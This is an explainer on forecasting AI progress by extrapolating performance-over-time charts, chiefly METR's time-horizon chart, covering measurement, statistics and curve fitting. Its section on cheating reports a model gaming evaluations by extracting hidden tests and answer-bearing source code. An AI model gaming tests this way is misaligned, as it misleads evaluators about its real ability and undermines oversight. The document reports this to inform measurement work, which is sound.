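# Forecasting AI from charts of performance against time

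## What a progress chart is and how a date is read from it

A progress chart plots how well a technology performs, or what it costs, against the calendar date. A forecaster draws a trend through the past points, extends it into the future, and notes the date when it reaches a level that matters. Forecasters have long used this technique for computer chips, and since 2025 one such chart has been at the centre of public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). "Progress chart" is not a technical term, and writers on technology forecasting usually call the technique trend extrapolation.

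The vertical axis of a progress chart shows a measure of performance, such as a benchmark score, the price per unit or the number of components on a chip. The horizontal axis shows calendar time, usually each product's release date. The forecaster fits a line or curve, called the trend, to the points, often only to those at the frontier (the best performance that any system had reached by a given date). The threshold is the level of performance that the forecast is about, and the crossing date is the date on which performance first reaches it.

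In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points covering the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of Moore's law. The points showed the number of components per integrated circuit at which each component cost least to make. That number doubled every 12 months along the line, which Moore extended to 1975, where it reached 65,000 components. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the line passed through a little over 60 components in 1965.

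### A short history

Attempts to predict technology are older than Moore's chart, and it is hard to credit any one text with founding the method. The bibliography of Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* goes back to a 1937 article on predicting inventions and includes two general books on technological forecasting from the late 1960s. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, dates the start of a structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would be militarily important. It describes *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 study for the US Army Air Forces, as "arguably" the beginning of modern technology forecasting.

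A panel of scientists under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán wrote that study. General Henry Arnold had told them to think twenty years ahead, and they produced thirty-odd volumes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*. They relied on expert judgement rather than fitted trend lines, as did the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the Air Force soon afterwards. In Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The post-war military work established forecasting as something a government could commission. The habit of reading forecasts off measured data owes more to Moore and to the growth of forecasting in private industry during the 1960s and 1970s.

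Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the component count of complex circuits against their year of introduction. Moore's law has since become the standard example of the technique, though sources differ on the doubling time (the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles). The 1965 figure was 12 months, while *Technological forecasting*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives two years. Over a decade, a quantity grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every 12 months and by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years.

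Later researchers asked whether chips were a special case. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied a generalised version of Moore's law to historical data on 53 technologies. They used past forecast errors to make distributional forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one value.

The AI chart that now attracts the most attention comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It shows the time horizon of successive AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star, places the chart in a line with Moore's chart and the stock analyst Mary Meeker's slides on internet growth from the early 2000s. Wall Street investors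 study METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. METR also wants to inform policymakers, although the enthusiasm that the article documents is mostly among investors, AI companies and researchers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin, a critic of the chart, likewise describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it.

### The logarithmic axis and the doubling rule

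Most of these charts have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 40. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore climbs the same distance in every interval, and its points lie on a straight line. In symbols, if performance starts at P₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years

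P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ P(t) = log₂ P₀ + t/T.

The logarithm of performance rises by 1/T each year, and that constant is the slope of the line.

A logarithmic axis is also practical because the values can span an enormous range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On an ordinary axis 30 centimetres tall, with Opus 4.6 at the top, the point for GPT-3.5 would sit a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom, and nobody could see a trend among the early models. Farmer and Lafond report that the costs of other technologies tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ from one technology to the next, and a logarithmic axis suits that pattern too.

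Solving the equation for time gives the rule by which a forecaster turns a chart into a date:

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. Suppose a technology's performance is 10 and doubles every two years, and the threshold is 80. The ratio is 8, so reaching the threshold takes three doublings (10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80), or six years. Extending the gain of the first two years at a constant five units a year would give 14 years instead. For a falling price, the same rule applies with the ratio inverted and the halving time in place of the doubling time.

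An error of a factor of two in the threshold or the present level changes the wait by only one doubling time. If the threshold in the invented case should have been 160 instead of 80, the wait grows from six years to eight. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so the error in years is larger when the threshold is further away. At three years per doubling instead of two, the six years become nine.

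A date read from METR's chart can shift by about a year depending on how far back the forecaster starts the line. For example, the threshold might be a task that takes a person a working month, or 160 hours. Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, so reaching the threshold requires a 13.3-fold increase, or about 3.7 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the chart, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the crossing comes about 26 months after February 2026, in the spring of 2028. The Star gives a doubling time of three to four months for the more recent models. At four months, the crossing comes after 15 months, in the spring of 2027.

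### Two questions for one line

A reader can use a progress chart to forecast how good a technology will be by a given date, or when it will be a given amount better. To forecast the level, the reader starts at the date on the horizontal axis, goes up to the trend and reads across. In the invented case, the level after five years is 10 × 2^2.5, or about 57. Moore forecast a level in 1965 when he chose the year 1975 and read off the component count. To forecast the date, the reader starts at the threshold on the vertical axis, goes across to the trend and reads down. Arguments about when AI will be able to do some kind of work are about this second kind of forecast.

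If the trend is a single exact line, the performance at a given date and the date of a given performance can each be worked out from the other. With any uncertainty, they need separate treatment. Suppose performance could be anywhere from half to double what the line indicates. If the technology's performance doubles every two years, the crossing date could be up to two years early or late. If it doubles every ten years, the date could be off by up to ten years either way. Progress could also stall. If the invented technology levels off at 70, a forecast of its level after ten years still has a correct answer, but a forecast of when it reaches 80 does not, because it never does. A forecaster who reports only a range of dates doesn't allow for that outcome.

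### Technical and financial thresholds

Some thresholds are technical levels, such as a number of components, a pass mark or a task of a certain length. An organisation may decide in advance what it will do by the time a threshold is reached. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and its AI development easier to monitor.

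Other thresholds are financial. When the vertical axis shows a price, the threshold is often the price of whatever people use now, because buyers have a reason to switch once the new technology is cheaper. That threshold can move, since sellers of the alternative may cut their prices too. Another financial threshold is a spending limit. The forecaster plots the cost of keeping the trend going and estimates when it will exceed what anyone is willing to pay. Progress could slow from that date, because the trend may have to continue on less money than its past rate required.

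### What the reading assumes

A date read this way depends on four assumptions that the chart does not show: the measure keeps its meaning, the curve keeps its shape, the inputs keep growing, and the threshold is the right one.

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that models usually ace a test almost as soon as someone introduces it, researchers then write a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared with the old. That leaves no long series to draw a line through. METR designed its measure to last longer, but it has changed too. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and the values changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). In May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier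 AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A working month is about ten times that long. In November METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

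The shape of the curve is an assumption because past points can fit several curves about equally well. An exponential looks just like the early part of an S-curve, which later levels off at a ceiling, and the LessWrong entry adds that every real exponential has eventually stopped growing. A trend can also steepen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a trend becomes twice as steep, the remaining time to reach any level on the chart halves. Someone who had fitted a straight line in September 2025 could not have seen this change coming from the points.

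The trend on a progress chart depends on inputs such as money, researchers and computing power, and it continues only if they do. The National Research Council's main caution about extrapolation is that past data may be a poor guide if the forces that shaped the trend change substantially. For AI, it is not settled which inputs matter most. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. METR called that figure very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. If the figure is roughly right, a forecaster who tracked only computing power would have missed the main cause.

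The threshold may be wrong even if everything else in the forecast is right. METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because the benchmark's tasks are cleaner than most paid work and need less background knowledge. Raising the threshold could correct for this. If real work requires a level eight times higher than the benchmark suggests, the trend reaches it three doublings later, or one year later at four months per doubling. But this correction works only if the gap between the benchmark and the workplace stays constant, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is widening. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, in which the length of task that models completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months of data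 from one company are too little to establish a growth rate reliably. But if Naam is right, performance on real work follows a line with a smaller slope, and no single adjustment to the threshold will give the correct date.

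## What the vertical axis measures

Most AI benchmarks report a percentage, the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Percentages make a poor vertical axis because they have a floor and a ceiling. Two models of different ability can both score 0% on a hard test, and a much better model can gain only a point or two if its predecessor already scored near 100%. In between, the score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. If most of the questions are about equally hard, scores can jump from low to high within a few releases even though the models improved steadily.

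The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. A straight line through the 5% and 97.6% scores would pass 100% in October 2026. The two scores also come from different versions of the test. The 5% refers to the original 50 problems and the 97.6% to a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

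A forecaster can stretch the ends of a percentage scale by converting each score p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. But the choice of scale can change the conclusion. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log odds, a gain of one unit on the old test corresponded to a gain of 0.98 units on the new one. In raw percentages the figure was 1.31, and in logarithms of the percentages it was 1.98. Depending on the scale, the same twelve scores therefore show progress on the new test as about equally fast, a third faster or twice as fast.

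### From timed human work to a time horizon

The vertical axis of METR's time horizon chart is human working time, which has no built-in maximum. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

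The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, and adjusts the set-up using a small group of practice tasks. METR then runs the model about six to eight times on each task in the main set. A scorer marks each run pass or fail, and reviewers check the runs that look like cheating.

From these results METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives the formula, which one can rewrite as

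p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because similar tasks come in families, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, and a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

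Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning that it has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. A logistic curve of success against the natural log of task length, with a slope of 0.6, comes close to METR's results for the model. On that curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. If the slope were 1 and the 50% horizon were unchanged, the 80% horizon would be three hours. A forecaster who needs reliable work should therefore use the 80% series, where the horizon can be ten times shorter than at 50%.

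To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon varies.

### How to read a horizon

A 12-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split the work among many people or many copies of a model.

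An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If the runs were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs should have produced all passes or all failures, but 83% did. Something other than length evidently decides whether a given AI can do a given task, and repeated runs add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

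METR sets the scale by timing contractors, who come to each task without the background that an employee would have, so it thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, although it found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. In a follow-up study, METR judged the AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and performance dropped substantially.

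Critics often ask for a horizon at 99% reliability, since an assistant that fails half the time is of limited use. METR replies that measuring this would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter more. If faulty scoring rejects every correct answer on 2% of the tasks, no model can reach 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has the measurements to check it.

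### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number instead of building a single long-lasting one. Nguyen and Fithian describe its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a major alternative to the time horizon and note that both use item-response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams. The theory treats each result as the outcome of a contest between the ability of the person or model and the difficulty of the question or test. In a simple version,

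expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Benchmarks of different difficulty can share a scale as long as some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. The formula puts its capability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are 4 units apart. A later model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is therefore 4 units above an early model that scored 50% on the easy one. The later model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark, where further improvement would barely raise its score. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as people keep adding harder ones.

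The drawback is that a unit of the index has no meaning outside it. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. The size of a unit is also a convention. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167, while GPT-5, from August 2025, has a score of 150. The 17-point difference doesn't show what Astra can do that GPT-5 could not. This is a particular problem for forecasting a date, because the forecaster has to name a threshold, and no score obviously corresponds to, say, doing a software engineer's job.

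Some forecasters convert the index back into human time. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. Seventeen points would be 3.4 doublings, or tasks about ten times as long. But this conversion depends on METR's chart, and it is least reliable for the newest models because METR has few tasks long enough to check it.

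### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's logarithmic axis, the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps represent similar gains in ability. In its formula, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship with a flexible curve, using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks.

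The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI with a 4-minute horizon had nearly the same chance of success at any task length as one with a 15-minute horizon. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so part of the steep climb in the years after its release may reflect an oddity of the tasks.

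Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted results better on task families left out of the fitting, on all 12 accuracy measures they report. For individual AIs, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and the improvement came largely from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curve and the old one nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each AI's general ability without converting them into human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published values after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, even if its labels in minutes and hours are misleading in places.

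That matters more for the future than for the past. No task in the suite takes people longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that length. If there is another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, horizons will rise quickly across it even if the underlying ability improves no faster than before, while a steep stretch would look like a slowdown.

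### How much the statistics can move a value

A top model's horizon depends on choices that have little to do with the model. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that pulled every curve towards a shallower slope. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

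This dependence can produce odd results. In an experiment in the same research note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes so that every attempt counted as a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 50% horizon of a model near the end of the suite therefore partly reflects its failures on tasks that take people a few minutes.

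METR went on to compare the main sources of uncertainty, which it summarises roughly as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | For recent models, 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon 40% lower; most other models within 5–10% |
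| Noise in the human times | 50% horizons of top models perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible; 80% horizons perhaps 20% higher |

Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and almost all of the drop came from a handful of optimisation problems, a type of task on which Opus 4.6 does especially well in general. METR's explanation, that a few tasks can shift a model's result a long way, therefore seems more likely than the model having seen the answers in training.

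The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest measured times are likely to be long partly because of measurement error, which inflates the horizons of the best models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler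 could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

### Running out of long tasks

The time scale has no upper limit, but the tasks used to place models on it only go up to a certain length. When METR moved from its first suite to version 1.1 in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR, the change lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% and GPT-5 by 55%. GPT-5's estimate rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours, although the model itself had not changed.

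Old models were revised down and new ones up, so the trend became steeper. Costa measured this on seven systems with values from both suites, and found that each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that rate, a tenfold increase on the old suite becomes a 16-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who combined old values for early models with new values for recent ones would mistake some of the effect of changing suites for progress. Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only a ratio that differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems measured on both suites.

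In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called version 1.1 "nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a single task can have a large effect on any value in that range. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, at the limit of what the suite can measure reliably. The tracker had no values at the time for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The chart shows the frontier only among models METR has had time to test, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

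The suite that METR introduced in November 2026 extends the range again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But for much of the added range, the human times are estimates, which can be rough. Where METR had both estimates and actual timings for tasks in its older suite, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each of dozens of tasks would give more reliable numbers, but would be slow and expensive.

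METR has also begun to use tasks that do not fit on a time scale. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Like percentage scores, such results have a floor at zero. A zero shows that models cannot yet do the work, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how fast models are improving or when they will succeed.

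### Cheating and harnesses

Models sometimes pass a task without solving it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

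Scoring a dishonest pass as a failure gives a lower horizon than scoring it as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how dishonest passes were treated. The lowest and highest values are about 4.6 doublings apart, or around a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and dropping the run leaves a different selection of tasks for each model. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

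The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A forecaster comparing models should plot the Standard result, since the other models took the test under the same conditions. The higher score may be more relevant for forecasting what customers can do with the product, if they get the same software. Mixing the two kinds of result in one series would produce a jump caused by the change of harness.

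METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, because a poor match would understate what the model can do. Each point on METR's chart therefore measures a model together with the best scaffold METR found in the time it had, and better scaffolds account for some unknown part of the slope.

### One programme and few cross-checks

Few independent measurements exist that could show how much of the trend is due to METR's tasks and methods. In a single-author preprint, Costa audits the public record up to 12 August 2026. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative findings. Costa puts the effective number of sources at 1.85, meaning that the record is about as varied as if that many sources had contributed equally. The 52 findings probably overstate the amount of separate evidence, because they cover 26 systems at two success rates each, and both rates come from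 the same fitted curve. Costa does not present the concentration as METR's fault, and credits its documentation of limitations and failures with making the audit possible.

The audit also shows how hard it would be to replace the date on the horizontal axis with something closer to a cause of progress, the most obvious being the computing power used in training. Of the 62 systems Costa selected, only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack an estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have an estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Costa's selection is not a complete list of models, so a different sample would change the proportions. The split between closed and open systems would probably remain, because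 it results from what companies disclose and which models METR tests.

AI companies' records of their own work provide one outside check on time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the task length at which the agents succeeded half the time in October was at most about two or three hours, far below the working week in METR's November update. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and at about nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

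Part of this gap comes from using different people's time to measure task length. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's task lengths, so an hour of a company researcher's time may correspond to several hours on METR's axis. Even after adjusting for this, a gap of three or four times would remain at the 80% level. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, and its tasks are the ones its researchers happened to give an agent, a mix that may change as agents improve. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone who wants to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job may do better to plot a short series of results from that job than a long series from METR's suite.

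## Which curve to draw through the points

After picking a measure, a forecaster has to choose a formula for the trend and how many years of data to fit it to. Either choice can move the crossing date by years, and the past data are often little help in deciding.

### Exponential, logistic and faster growth

Written with a growth rate k instead of a doubling time, exponential growth is

h(t) = h₀ × e^(kt),

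where h is the level at time t (a time horizon in minutes, for instance) and the doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. The logistic curve, the usual S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here m is the date of the inflection point, where the level is half the ceiling and the gain per year is largest. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the formula is close to an exponential. At any level h, the logistic curve lies below that exponential by the fraction h/K. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and half as high at the inflection point. If a single reading is only accurate to within a factor of two, a forecaster can't detect the bend from it until the technology is about halfway to its ceiling.

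In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The hyperbolic curve h(t) = A/(s − t) is an extreme case. The level doubles whenever the time left until date s halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at s. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before s. The AI 2027 scenario uses a milder curve, in which each doubling is shorter than the last by a smaller fixed percentage.

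The table shows three hypothetical technologies that start at level 1 and at first double about once a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and each doubling on the fastest curve takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 124 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 995 |
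| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | about 11,700 |

For six years the curves stay within about a factor of two of one another, which is roughly the uncertainty in one of METR's horizons. All three reach a threshold of 100 at similar times: the fastest curve after 5.8 years, the exponential after 6.6, and the S-curve after 6.8. The fastest curve reaches a threshold of 10,000 after 9.9 years and the exponential after 13.3, but the S-curve never reaches it.

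METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and until growth slows, small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three readings at equal intervals determine it. Suppose the first two are 10 and 20. A third reading of 38 gives a ceiling of 200, 39 gives 400, and 39.5 gives 800. At 40, only about 5% above 38, the curve is exponential and has no ceiling, and at 41 growth is faster than exponential.

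### How far back the line should go

A forecaster who chooses an exponential still has to decide which date to start the fit from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both the old and the new set of tasks. The last two columns below convert the doubling times for the new set into growth per year and the date when the trend would reach a working month of 160 hours, again counting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

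| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (95% interval 162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The 196.5-day doubling time comes from a series that combines old and new results, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old values. For models released since 2023, switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time by 34 days. Moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2023 had about the same effect, shortening it by 30 days on the old tasks.

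More recent data have barely changed these two longer-run rates. In *Old/New*, Poleg reports that METR's fitted doubling times for a series running to April 2026 are about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

If you fit the trend to a long window, you assume that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it now. A shorter window contains fewer models, and the slope quickly becomes more uncertain as the window shrinks. If releases come at a steady rate and scatter independently around the trend, the uncertainty in the slope is proportional to 1/W^1.5, where W is the length of the window. Halving the window makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain, because it leaves half as many points over half the time.

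METR's first evidence of a speed-up was thin. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240), but 143 days using only models from 2024. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was also further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the 2026 update, notes that the early estimate of faster growth was based on only six data points.

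Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. For example, the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. METR therefore has more confidence in the slope than in any single value.

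Errors that affect only the newest models are more worrying, because they change the slope of the line. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. By METR's rough figure, correcting for noisy task lengths would lower the best models' horizons by 30%, or about half a doubling. The horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o in May 2024 (about 5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes), so an error of this size would not account for the speed-up.

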